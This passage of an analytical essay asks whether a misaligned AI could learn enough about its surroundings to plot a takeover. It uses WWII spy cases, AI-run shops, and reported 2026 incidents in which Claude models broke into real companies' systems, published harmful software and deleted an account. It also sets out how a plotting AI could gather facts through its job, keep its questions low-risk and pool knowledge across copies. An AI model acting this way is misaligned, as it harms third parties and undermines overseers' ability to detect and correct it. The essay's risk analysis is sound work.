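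In the First World War, by contrast, Germany sent at least 120 spies to Britain, and MI5 caught 65 of them, according to MI5's own history. Some of the others were on neutral ships and reported only what they could see in British ports, so they didn't need to pass as British. According to the same history, a security service shouldn't be judged by its arrests. MI5 caught a record number of spies in 1915 and none in 1918, when it was probably doing a better job, because Germany by then had trouble recruiting anyone to go.

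Jan Willem Ter Braak, whose real name was Engelbertus Fukken, is the best-known exception to the failures of 1940. He lived in lodgings in Cambridge from early November until his death. His body was found in an air-raid shelter on April 1, 1941, and MI5 concluded that he had failed to contact Germany, run out of money and shot himself. His identity card contained five gross technical errors, but either nobody checked it or those who did missed them.

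If Ter Braak dealt with three people a day for 150 days, and each meeting had a 1% chance of exposing him, his chance of lasting that long would have been about 1% (0.99⁴⁵⁰ ≈ 0.01). The real risk per meeting was therefore probably much lower, although Drücke and Eriksen were caught in what may have been their first conversation in Britain. A likely explanation is that most of the danger came in the first few hours, when an agent was wet or lost and had a parachute to hide. A lodger whom the neighbours had seen every day for a month attracted less attention. Ter Braak's mission still failed, but nobody noticed at the time, so the British got no warning from it.

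Agents with an ordinary reason to be in the country could do better still. Werner Strebel, a Swiss journalist, came to London just before the war and stayed until it ended. MI5 questioned him in 1940 and 1941 without result. A captured Abwehr officer revealed only in 1946 that the Germans had recruited Strebel in 1939 to report on the RAF, and that he had sent them several letters in secret writing, according to The National Archives' *Werner Strebel, German Intelligence Agent*. MI5 also alerted the ports in May 1940 to a suspected German agent called Moerz. According to Professional Security, it gave up looking for him in July 1941, after one officer thought he had seen Moerz waiting tables in a Chinese restaurant near Piccadilly Circus.

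These cases cast some doubt on the belief that MI5 controlled every German spy in Britain, which Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 3)* calls an article of faith. They also show why nobody can work out the true rate of capture, since some spies may never have been identified. Historians would know Strebel only as a journalist if the Abwehr officer hadn't talked.

The Soviet Union prepared some of its agents for much longer. Gordon Lonsdale was an "illegal", a spy who lives under a false identity without the protection of an embassy. He told MI5 that he had joined the KGB in 1940 and its illegals branch in 1949. In Britain he handled two people who passed on secrets from the naval base at Portland. A Polish intelligence officer gave the West a tip about one of his sources, and MI5 followed the source to Lonsdale. Special Branch police arrested him in 1961 because of that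 tip, not because of a mistake about everyday life in Britain.

Ursula Kuczynski, a Soviet agent code-named Sonia, got into Britain in the winter of 1940–41 by marrying an Englishman, as Coldspur's *Sonia's Radio* recounts. She later became the contact of Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave away atomic secrets. Anthony Blunt, who spied for Moscow from inside MI5, was English and already knew the country's customs. He supplied so much information that in 1943 Soviet intelligence decided he must be part of a British deception.

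Ignorance of everyday local facts exposed agents when they were in unfamiliar surroundings among suspicious people and hadn't been able to rehearse. Strebel's work as a journalist gave him a reason to be in London and time to get used to it. Nobody in Cambridge seems to have been suspicious enough of Ter Braak to check his card properly, and Lonsdale had years to practise.

### A reader who has never been there

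A modern language model has read far more about Britain than any Abwehr agent had, but it has never lived there. It would know about pub opening hours and how British people write the number one. It could probably explain why a station in 1940 had no name board, because people have since written about it. The rule against name boards was only a few months old when Drücke and Eriksen encountered it. A model can be caught out in the same way by anything that changed after its training ended, and by arrangements that nobody wrote down because everyone in the building already knew them.

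Drücke had presumably bought many railway tickets before he came to Scotland, and he could see the stationmaster's face. An AI that works through text may not be able to tell that a clerk has started to wonder about it. But it has no accent or wet shoes to arouse suspicion, and if a company has put it to work, it has as good a reason to be there as Strebel had to be in London. People also expect software to go wrong, so someone who sees an AI make an odd mistake will usually assume that it is a bug, and will usually be right. A stranger who made an equally odd mistake in September 1940, such as not knowing where he was, might well be a spy.

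## Mistakes AI agents have made for want of situational knowledge

In early 2025 Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model worked as an agent, an AI system that carries out a long task by itself. It had to deal with suppliers, prices and strangers in a building it had never seen, as an AI raising money for a takeover might, though it wasn't plotting anything. Many of its mistakes involved situational knowledge, or knowledge of one's own circumstances, such as where one is, what is customary there and what is real.

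### The shop in the office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop run by Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the staff called Claudius. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, an office messaging service. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, sent people to fill the fridge. It also acted as the wholesaler, though Claudius didn't know this. Claudius could process only a limited amount of text at once, so it had to write itself notes about things like its cash balance.

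The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. It refused to sell them anything dangerous, and it was good at finding suppliers of unusual products such as Dutch chocolate milk. But the shop lost money, most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

Anthropic describes the mistakes in some detail, so it is possible to make a reasonable guess at the main cause of each:

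| Mistake | Likely main cause |
|---|---|
| Told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist | Missing fact, perhaps because of poor memory; Claudius made up the details |
| Quoted prices for metal cubes without finding out what they cost | Poor judgement, since it could have looked up the cost |
| Didn't take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells online for $15 | Poor judgement |
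| Charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could get one free | Poor judgement, since a customer had told it about the other fridge |
| Announced an end to discount codes, then offered them again within days | Poor judgement, probably made worse by lack of memory |
| Claimed to be a person | Unclear |

Few of these mistakes came only from a missing fact. Claudius didn't know what a tungsten cube cost, but it had a search tool and could have looked up the cost before quoting a price. It also gave customers payment details it had made up instead of asking someone for the right ones. Neither gap would have done much harm if Claudius had noticed it. This is some evidence against the titotal reader's assumption that an AI unable to do a backflip would know it couldn't, although Claudius was much less capable than the AI that reader had in mind.

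Claudius's claim to be a person is harder to explain. On March 31, it described a conversation about restocking with somebody called Sarah at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also said it had gone in person to sign a contract at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional home of the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it couldn't wear clothes, it tried to send Anthropic's security team a lot of emails. Then it noticed that the date was April Fool's Day. It wrote notes about an imaginary meeting in which security had explained the whole thing as a joke, and went back to work.

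Claudius lost track overnight of the most basic fact about itself, that it was a digital agent, even though its instructions included this. Cotra expected a much more capable AI to find facts about itself as obvious as the fact that objects fall. Claudius's instructions also included some false information about its situation, for example that it was using email when it was really using Slack. This may have confused it, but Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode.

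### Better tools and an onion contract

Later in the year Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Claudius newer models, Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and better tools. A follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), says that Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock, and that it had a system for keeping customer records and a web browser for comparing suppliers. One of the most useful changes was making it check prices and delivery times before it promised anything. Prices rose and customers waited longer, but loss-making weeks largely disappeared, even though Claudius had opened shops in New York and London. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the tools, since they changed together, and customers had also grown tired of pressing for discounts.

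Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager called Seymour Cash, which helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused and tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic thinks Cash had many of the same blind spots as Claudius because they ran on the same model. A misaligned AI that asked another copy of itself to look for flaws in a plan would have the same problem.

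Some of the remaining mistakes did involve facts. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Cash were ready to go ahead until somebody told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law that bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour. That was well below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

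A model trained on much of the internet has probably read about both laws, and might well have described them correctly if asked. But a customer's friendly message about onions didn't prompt it to think about the law. So an AI can also fail because it has learned a fact but doesn't recall it when it's needed, and more reading won't fix that.

Wall Street Journal reporters later tested the shop in their newsroom and, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, manipulated the agent into giving away everything it had. An Anthropic employee had similarly convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for his choice of name for the AI manager. Claudius couldn't see who was in a room or ask around at lunch, but it could have asked the employee for evidence, so this was mainly bad judgement.

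### A café without a stove

By 2026 Andon Labs thought running a vending machine was "too easy" for the best models, according to a post quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and $100,000. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna interviewed and hired staff, but also got their schedules wrong and placed large orders for things the shop didn't need.

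Another Andon Labs agent, Mona, ran a café in Stockholm, and its mistakes are a clearer case of missing physical knowledge. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona bought 120 eggs in its first week of ordering stock, though the café had no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they told it that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept going bad, so it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed its strangest purchases to customers on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. AP's *The barista is human* (2026) reports that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales since mid-April, but that Mona had less than $5,000 of its budget left.

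Mona, an AI agent managing a café, ordered 120 eggs without knowing that the café had no stove, which anyone standing there could see. The mistake was easy to notice because the eggs were delivered to people who then had to do something with them. A misaligned AI that relied on human workers would have some of its mistakes exposed in the same way. But Mona also learned about the stove for the price of the eggs, and it kept its job. People tolerate mistakes like this from a new manager, so an AI with a real job can learn a good deal by making them.

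### Real companies taken for part of an exercise

Much more serious mistakes came to light in July 2026. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations across six of those runs.

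All the runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The models were told that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but Anthropic and the firm that had built the exercises had misunderstood each other and left a connection open. The instructions also put no limits on where a model could look for the flag. When the models couldn't get it from the fictional company, they looked elsewhere and reached real systems. They were running without the safeguards that normally block this kind of activity.

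Each model reacted differently when it saw signs that its target was real.

Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that had almost the same name as a real one. In four separate runs, it found the real company's website and broke in. It recognized in all four that the system was real, but this never made it stop. In two, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.

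Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish harmful software on PyPI, a public library of programs, hoping the fictional company would install it. It noted early on that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". But it didn't recognize the genuine organisations vouching for the security of its connections and concluded that somebody had made them up. It also took the 2026 date on the computers' clocks as proof that the environment was staged.

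Mythos 5 presumably thought it was still 2025, as a model may if little of its training text comes from later. In a later test, one Claude model reasoned this way, arguing that security certificates on the real internet would have dates in 2025. Drücke's knowledge of station name boards had been out of date in the same way. But Mythos 5 could have worked out that people use a model for months after its training ends. Once it had decided that everything was staged, it never seriously reconsidered. When real security companies' scanners began to install its software, it took them for actors following a script.

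The agent also had a lot of trouble getting the account it needed to publish anything. The account required an email address, and most email providers required a phone number. It couldn't find a free number, so it tried several ways of getting money to buy one, including looking for cryptocurrency, but all of them failed. It entered a card number that programmers use for testing at one checkout page, because it thought the checkout was simulated too. Eventually it found a free email provider that PyPI accepted. The agent took more than 1,300 actions to get from choosing this plan to publishing the software.

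An unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the fictional company's machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model checked whether the internet it could reach was real. After thinking about this at great length, it decided that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet and that the machines near its old target belonged to other contestants. It broke into one of those machines. Later it recognized the name of a real company and stopped on its own.

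These models were doing the task Anthropic had given them, and Anthropic found no sign that they had aims of their own, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. So the incidents can show how far an AI may misread its situation, but not how carefully a plotting AI would check its understanding of that situation.

### How much was really ignorance

Anthropic at first explained the break-ins mostly by the models' false belief that the targets were part of a simulation, which led them to act as though nobody could get hurt. *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, a response on the forum LessWrong, argued that this explanation needed more careful thought about what it means for a model to believe something when its reasoning is motivated. By August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed motivated reasoning and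 recklessness, though it still thought the false statement about internet access had contributed. It advised testers to tell a model not to use the internet instead of telling it that it had no access.

On September 9, Anthropic published a much longer investigation and said it had been wrong to make such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said. Its researchers had shown other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said the system was real in only 1% of its actions. In the rest, it had either described what it saw as part of the simulation or ignored the question.

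As with the onion contract, the model could recognize the facts when asked directly but didn't apply them while busy with something else. This case is more worrying because the mistakes all favoured carrying on. The researchers paused the record at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be affecting real systems. Soon after it chose its plan, it admitted the possibility in up to about 88% of its answers. By the time it published the software, the figure was close to zero, although the evidence had become stronger. It was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm in a note it thought nobody would read (27% compared with 13%).

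One way to find out whether ignorance caused an action is to supply the missing fact and see whether the action changes. The researchers did this by restarting the models partway through the incidents with altered evidence:

| Model | What the researchers added | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | It said the target might be real in 88% of replays instead of about 11%, but acted about as often |
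| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | It stopped trying to publish the software by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | Almost no change; it still acted against the company in about two-thirds of replays |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | It acted in about 23% of replays, mostly just reading pages |
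| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | It stopped in every replay, compared with 5.5% without the statement |

Knowledge did make a difference, but mostly when somebody stated the fact so plainly that the model couldn't dispute it. Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, but it was wrong about having permission and rarely checked. When the researchers asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time, but it always conceded that nobody had given it authorisation when they then asked who had.

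The replays also make the research model's decision to stop look less reassuring. In them, it had a 5.5% chance of stopping within ten actions of the point where it had originally stopped. If it had the same, independent chance in every later stretch of ten, it would need about 120 actions to reach an even chance of stopping (1 − 0.945¹² ≈ 0.49). Anthropic points out that the chances may not be independent, in which case the model might have carried on indefinitely.

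A separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute suggests that the false statement about internet access wasn't essential. The institute deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model still went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

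Anthropic hasn't found a single cause for the biased reasoning. It suspects models may lean towards thinking they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in simulations, where that conclusion is correct. When the researchers recreated the exercise on a simulated internet, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models did so only after saying their surroundings were fake, which in this case was true, so it is hard to tell how they would behave in a real company's systems.

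This bias could matter more to the argument about takeover than any single missing fact. An AI that explained away signs that its plan was going wrong would be more likely to act too early, as the optimists expect. But the models in these incidents were reasoning towards finishing a task somebody had set them, and a plotting AI might be more careful about its own plan.

### Gross errors that nobody saw for months

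An AI agent's mistake may go unnoticed for months, even one as conspicuous as spending hours attacking the wrong company because it thought the year was fake. Anthropic began its review on July 23 and found all three incidents the next day, but the earliest dated from April. When Anthropic reported them on July 30, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

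The delay turned out to be longer than that, because in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system during another exercise. The July search had missed a batch of records. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

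The January model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up eight times. The command for ending the task didn't work, so it carried on and found somebody else's machine. It almost never considered that the machine might have nothing to do with the exercise. The eight attempts to quit would have looked strange to an observer, but apparently nobody was watching the run.

The records were also unusually easy to understand. The models had written out their reasoning and hidden nothing, and Anthropic had kept the transcripts. Even so, Anthropic didn't look until a competitor's public admission prompted it to. A misaligned AI trying to avoid attention would presumably leave a less helpful record.

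Some people noticed part of what Mythos 5 had done. PyPI's automatic security system removed the software in less than an hour, and security companies' scanners had already picked it up. But harmful uploads usually come from human criminals, and this one gave little reason to suspect an AI. Nobody had traced it to an AI, so it wasn't yet a visible failure.

Automatic monitors might have helped. Anthropic later ran several over the records, and its new system for blocking suspicious actions caught the behaviour reliably. But another monitor, which checks records afterwards for sabotage and extreme recklessness, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model's repeated statements that everything was simulated had also misled the monitor. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning, leaving only its instructions, its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

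The mistakes also did less to stop the models than titotal's argument would suggest. The models in the four transcripts that Anthropic describes in detail all failed to find the flag because they were looking in the wrong place. But all four got into somebody else's systems, mostly with basic methods, and their ignorance didn't make them easy to see.

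## What an AI could learn from the access it is given

The models that broke into real companies in 2026 knew little about their surroundings beyond a short set of instructions, part of which was false. An AI with an ordinary job usually has much more information. Its deployment access is the documents, accounts, tools and conversations that people legitimately give it for its work. The optimists' second premise was that a misaligned AI can't learn the facts it lacks without a serious risk of giving itself away. Deployment access is probably the best reason to doubt this, because people want an AI that works for them to know how things are done.

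### What a job reveals

Suppose a company has an AI agent handle its invoices. Within a few weeks, the agent would learn most of the facts that the AI trying to sell a service online had lacked, at least for that company. It would see whose reply gets a stuck order moving, even if that differs from the procedure in the handbook. It wouldn't see the bank's rules, but it could infer some of them from the transfers the bank queried. If the bank had queried every transfer over $25,000 and none under $20,000, the agent could tell that the limit was probably between those amounts without testing it.

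Other kinds of access would reveal other things:

| Access | What an AI could learn | What would probably be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Email and calendars | Who gets consulted first, who is away, who never checks attachments | What people settle in the corridor |
| Code and its history | Which machines matter, what reviewers look for and what they miss | Why nobody dares to touch one old server |
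| Meeting records | Who disagrees with whom, and who usually wins | What people say once the recording stops |
| Customer conversations | What makes strangers pay, complain or give up | What the customers who never write are thinking |
| Questions to colleagues | Anything a colleague knows and can explain | What the colleague does by habit |

Written records can mislead, because people leave things out of emails that a court might read. An AI can correct for some of this by looking at what happened next. If the minutes of a meeting show that everyone supported a project, but nobody was working on it a month later, somebody with influence probably objected.

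It can also ask its colleagues, who answer its questions because the answers help it do its work. They also freely correct its mistakes, as the baristas in Stockholm did about the eggs. The Abwehr had to get its local knowledge from Snow, who was working for the British. An invoice agent's colleagues have no reason to lie to it unless they already suspect something. If they do, they could give it false facts, as MI5 did to the Abwehr.

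### How widely AI systems have such access

EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecasts that 30% of American internet users will use ChatGPT every week in 2026, compared with 21.8% for Gemini and 5.4% for Claude. But about 80% of Anthropic's business comes from companies, where a model can learn more about institutions than it can from consumers' everyday questions. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, eight of the ten largest companies in the United States pay to use Claude, and the number of customers spending at a rate of over $1 million a year doubled between February and early April, to more than 1,000. These figures don't show what information the customers let Claude see. A company might spend that much on a programming assistant that has no access to the finance department's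 email.

An AI plotting against its developers would learn most from working for them, and at Anthropic models do a large share of the work. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to an amended stock market filing described in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Claude also takes part in experiments, training data processing, model evaluations and security audits. Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People still supervise that work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

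An AI that helps with security audits may know where the weak points are, and one that helps evaluate models knows what the evaluations measure. Cotra expected her imaginary model Alex to learn this kind of thing from doing AI research, and that part of her scenario has largely come true.

A model working as a programming agent would see a lot of how a company's systems work but less of why people wanted them that way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent and found that, in a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Experts got more work out of Claude with each instruction than novices did, plausibly because they put more of what they know into the instruction. If so, the model gains that knowledge too.

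### Knowledge scattered among people

The economist Friedrich Hayek described the main obstacle in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, a 1945 essay against central planning. He argued that nobody has all the knowledge an economy depends on, because much of it concerns particular circumstances of time and place. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. The shipper could tell a planning office which steamers have room this week, but they might have sailed by the time anyone read his report.

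A plotting AI would be a bit like the planning office, since its plan might depend on facts about many places. Delay would matter less because the AI could read reports as fast as they arrived, but somebody would still have to write them.

Hayek's solution was the price system, which would help the AI too. When tin becomes scarce, its price goes up, and buyers use less of it without needing to know what happened at the mine. An AI with money could likewise hire a haulage firm without knowing which lorries were free. It would have more trouble with facts that nobody sells, such as whether a particular official lets odd requests through.

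Some of the facts a takeover depends on don't exist yet. For example, a data centre manager may never have had to choose between a government order to shut down and a convincing message from head office telling her to ignore it. She may not know what she would do, so the AI couldn't find out by reading her emails or asking her.

### Know-how that people can't put into words

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, either because they can't or because they never needed to. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, people can pick out a familiar face in a crowd without being able to say how they do it.

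In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. He found that nobody built one from written sources alone, and that those who succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already done it.

Modern AI has learned many things that nobody could put into words, which weakens the support Collins's finding seems to give the optimists. Programs that recognise faces learned to do it from photographs, without anyone writing down the rules. So it may not matter much whether people can describe what they do, as long as their work leaves enough examples behind. Work in computing usually does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test called CORE-Bench, in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months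 later they had little room left to improve on the test. Building a laser leaves far fewer traces, since no file records how hard somebody tightened a clamp or what they heard just before a part failed.

Most offices fall somewhere between the two. A purchasing manager might never refuse a request in writing but ignore the ones she dislikes, and an AI that worked with her for a few months would probably notice. It would also learn how she treats requests from an AI, which it couldn't have learned from older emails. Without a camera in the room, it would still miss the look she gives a colleague when one of its messages arrives.

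### Why copies don't automatically pool what they learn

When copies of a model work in ten offices, each copy can use only the text it is given in its own office. Reading that text doesn't change the model, and the other copies never see it, so no copy ends up with information about all ten offices, as a person who had worked in each of them would.

Suppose a plan needs ten facts, and each copy has an independent 1% chance of coming across each fact. Among a million copies, about 10,000 would know any particular fact, but the chance that even one copy knew all ten would be about one in a hundred trillion (10⁶ × 0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁴). Like Hayek's planners, the copies would face the problem that the knowledge they needed was scattered. If the plan needed only three facts, on average one copy would know them all (10⁶ × 0.01³ = 1). Facts about one workplace also tend to turn up together, so this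 would be much less of a problem for a plan to rob a single company than for a plan to disable a whole country's police.

Commercial AI systems in 2026 mostly retain information by saving text and rereading it later, as Claudius did with its notes. ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's earlier conversations since 2025. Anthropic added memory to Claude later that year and kept each project's memory separate, so that one client's confidential information wouldn't appear in another client's work. A model can also read only a limited amount of text at once, so it has to select what to save before it is clear what will be useful. A misaligned AI that summarised a year of email might leave out the only remark about a night guard.

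Saved text has another drawback for a plotting AI, because people can read it. A note about who approves new suppliers looks like part of the job, while a note about how this would help with a theft would look suspicious. But the AI might not need to write down the purpose. If its goals came from its training, every copy would already have them, and a copy that read an innocent list of facts might work out how the facts could serve those goals.

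Developers could pool what the copies learn by training the next model on records of the last one's work. Contracts with business customers often forbid this, though in 2025 Anthropic began training on the chats of ordinary users who allowed it. A model trained this way also may not remember a detail that came up in only one conversation, such as a clerk's name. Most widely used models still change only when the developer releases a new version. But Cursor, which makes programming tools, reported in 2025 that it was updating the model behind its code suggestions several times a day, based on which suggestions people accepted. Those updates taught the model something narrow, but if a developer updated a general agent the same way from its work for all customers, the copies would share knowledge without leaving notes for anyone to find.

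Copies of an AI at the same company can already share a lot of information. The ones that write Anthropic's code work on the same files, so each can read the comments and documentation that others have left. This makes pooling information easiest inside an AI company, where it would be most useful against the developers.

Access also leaves a record. An agent that opened 400 personnel files to process one invoice would be easy to catch if somebody looked, but Anthropic's own records of the break-ins went unexamined for months. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) acknowledges that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, and that the company had to change its methods to keep up. That report is about the economy, but a security team looking for plots would face some of the same difficulty.

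### When a question is worth asking

Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much better a person can expect to do after getting it. Let *V*₀ be the chance of success of the AI's best plan now, *V*₁ its average chance once it has the answer to a question, and *q* the added risk that asking will expose it. If exposure would end every plan, the question is worth asking when

*V*₁ − *V*₀ > *q* × *V*₁

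The left side is the gain from knowing the answer, and the right side is the expected loss from asking. In the earlier example of the telephone check on large transfers, *V*₀ was 45% and *V*₁ was 63%, so the AI could accept an added risk of up to about 29%.

That threshold assumed the answer was certain to be right. People often describe the official procedure instead of what they do, so suppose the answer is right only 80% of the time, whatever the truth is. *V*₁ then falls to about 55% and the acceptable risk to about 18%. An answer that was right less than about 57% of the time would be useless, because the AI would choose the same plan whatever it heard.

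Giving an AI a job mostly changes *q*. An invoice agent that asks whether the company confirms large transfers by telephone sounds conscientious, whereas a stranger who phones to ask the same thing sounds like a fraudster. If the agent's work already requires it to read the payment procedures, it learns the answer at no added risk.

The difference grows quickly if a plan depends on many facts. Suppose a plan works only if the AI has ten facts right, and it would guess each one correctly 80% of the time. If it guesses all ten, it succeeds about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). If it asks about all ten as an outsider, with a 5% risk each time, it succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). If it asks in the course of a job, with a 0.1% risk each time, it succeeds about 99% of the time.

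This probably overstates the AI's chance of going unnoticed, because the risks of asking each question aren't really independent. Ten questions that each look harmless may look much worse to somebody who reads them together. The AI could put them to different colleagues over several months, but they would all still be in the logs. An AI's job also makes only some questions ordinary. An invoice agent has no good reason to ask how quickly the company could shut down its data centre, although an agent helping to write the emergency procedures would.

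### Evidence from difficult diagnoses

In October 2026, Microsoft published strong evidence that AI can ask good questions. In a study in the journal *Science*, its diagnostic system correctly diagnosed 83% of very difficult medical cases, compared with 36% for generalist doctors who could consult reference materials (Fox News, *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test*, 2026). The system had to find out most of what it needed to know. It first decided what to ask about the patient's history, then used the answers to choose tests, and revised its theories as the results came in (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026). It also spent less on each case than the doctors did.

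*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how the system was tested on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system started with only a few sentences about each case. A second language model, the "gatekeeper", had the full case file and revealed a finding only in response to a specific request. If the system ordered a test that wasn't in the published case, the gatekeeper generated a plausible result, because replying that none was available would have hinted that the test was irrelevant. Doctors checked 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

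One model diagnosed medical cases by playing a panel of five doctors. One doctor ranked the most likely diseases, another picked the tests that would best tell them apart, a third looked for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth kept costs down, and a fifth checked for errors. OpenAI's o3 model working alone got 78.6% of the cases right at an average cost of $7,850. With the panel, it got 79.9% right at an average cost of $2,397. For a misaligned AI, a similar gain would mean learning the same amount from fewer or safer questions.

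Nori and colleagues found that the panel raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on average across models from several companies. That is better than one might expect given Seymour Cash, the AI manager that shared Claudius's blind spots because it ran on the same model. Explicitly telling a model to argue against its own favourite theory may catch some mistakes that a second copy with a similar outlook would let through.

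Learning how an office works is harder in some ways than diagnosing a patient. Doctors have a long list of known diseases and tests to choose from, while nobody has listed what might go wrong with a plot. The gatekeeper answered every clear question truthfully, or at least consistently, and never asked why anyone wanted to know. The system could also look up what each test would cost, using prices published by an American health system. An AI trying to avoid suspicion would have to guess how much suspicion each question would raise, and it might find out that it had guessed wrong only when somebody started to investigate it.

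## Whether rehearsal in simulation can replace real trials

An AI that couldn't ask about part of its plan without raising suspicion might still be able to rehearse it in a simulation on its own computers. It could fail there many times unseen before making a single attempt in the real world. This would help only with problems that also occurred in the simulation. Military planners have long faced the same difficulty, because they too have to practise in secret and may get only one attempt.

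### Two raids

In April 1980 the United States tried to rescue the Americans held hostage in Tehran. Eight helicopters set out to meet transport planes at a desert landing site called Desert One. The plan needed six, but only five were fit to go on, so the commanders called off the mission. As the force was leaving, a helicopter hit one of the planes, and eight men died.

The units had practised their own parts but never the whole operation. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, a review led by Admiral James Holloway found that a full rehearsal would probably have exposed weaknesses in the middle levels of command. The officer in charge at Desert One had no deputy and no fixed command post. A critique of the review, published by the Office of the Historian, links these problems to the lack of a full rehearsal of the Desert One stage.

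A rehearsal might have missed other problems. Holloway's group also wanted more helicopters and better preparation for bad weather. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the helicopter pilots were prepared to navigate only with night-vision goggles, and that putting Desert One near a road was probably riskier than the planners had imagined. A practice run on a clear night in an American desert could have succeeded without revealing either problem.

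Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, Navy SEALs rehearsed at full scale. They used a mock compound in North Carolina and another in the Nevada desert, where the elevation and ground were similar to Abbottabad's, according to Nellis Air Force Base. Two weeks before the raid, they went through the plan in front of senior commanders who were deciding whether to go ahead, as The Christian Science Monitor's *'No Easy Day'* recounts. It is hard to know which problems the rehearsals caught, because mistakes corrected in rehearsal don't usually appear in histories of a raid.

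It is much clearer what the rehearsals missed. One of the helicopters lost lift over the courtyard and came down hard. According to Forces News' *Navy SEALs surprise bin Laden's son Khalid*, the compound's solid walls had sent the air from the helicopter's rotors back up. The mock compound had a chain-link fence, which let the air through. The planners knew the real walls were solid, but apparently didn't know the difference would matter to a helicopter.

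Nobody on board was hurt, and the SEALs carried on. Two more helicopters had followed with fuel and a backup force, according to the 9/11 Memorial & Museum's *Operation Neptune Spear*. The plan could withstand a problem the rehearsals had missed, whereas the 1980 plan had too few spare helicopters.

### From simulated robots to real ones

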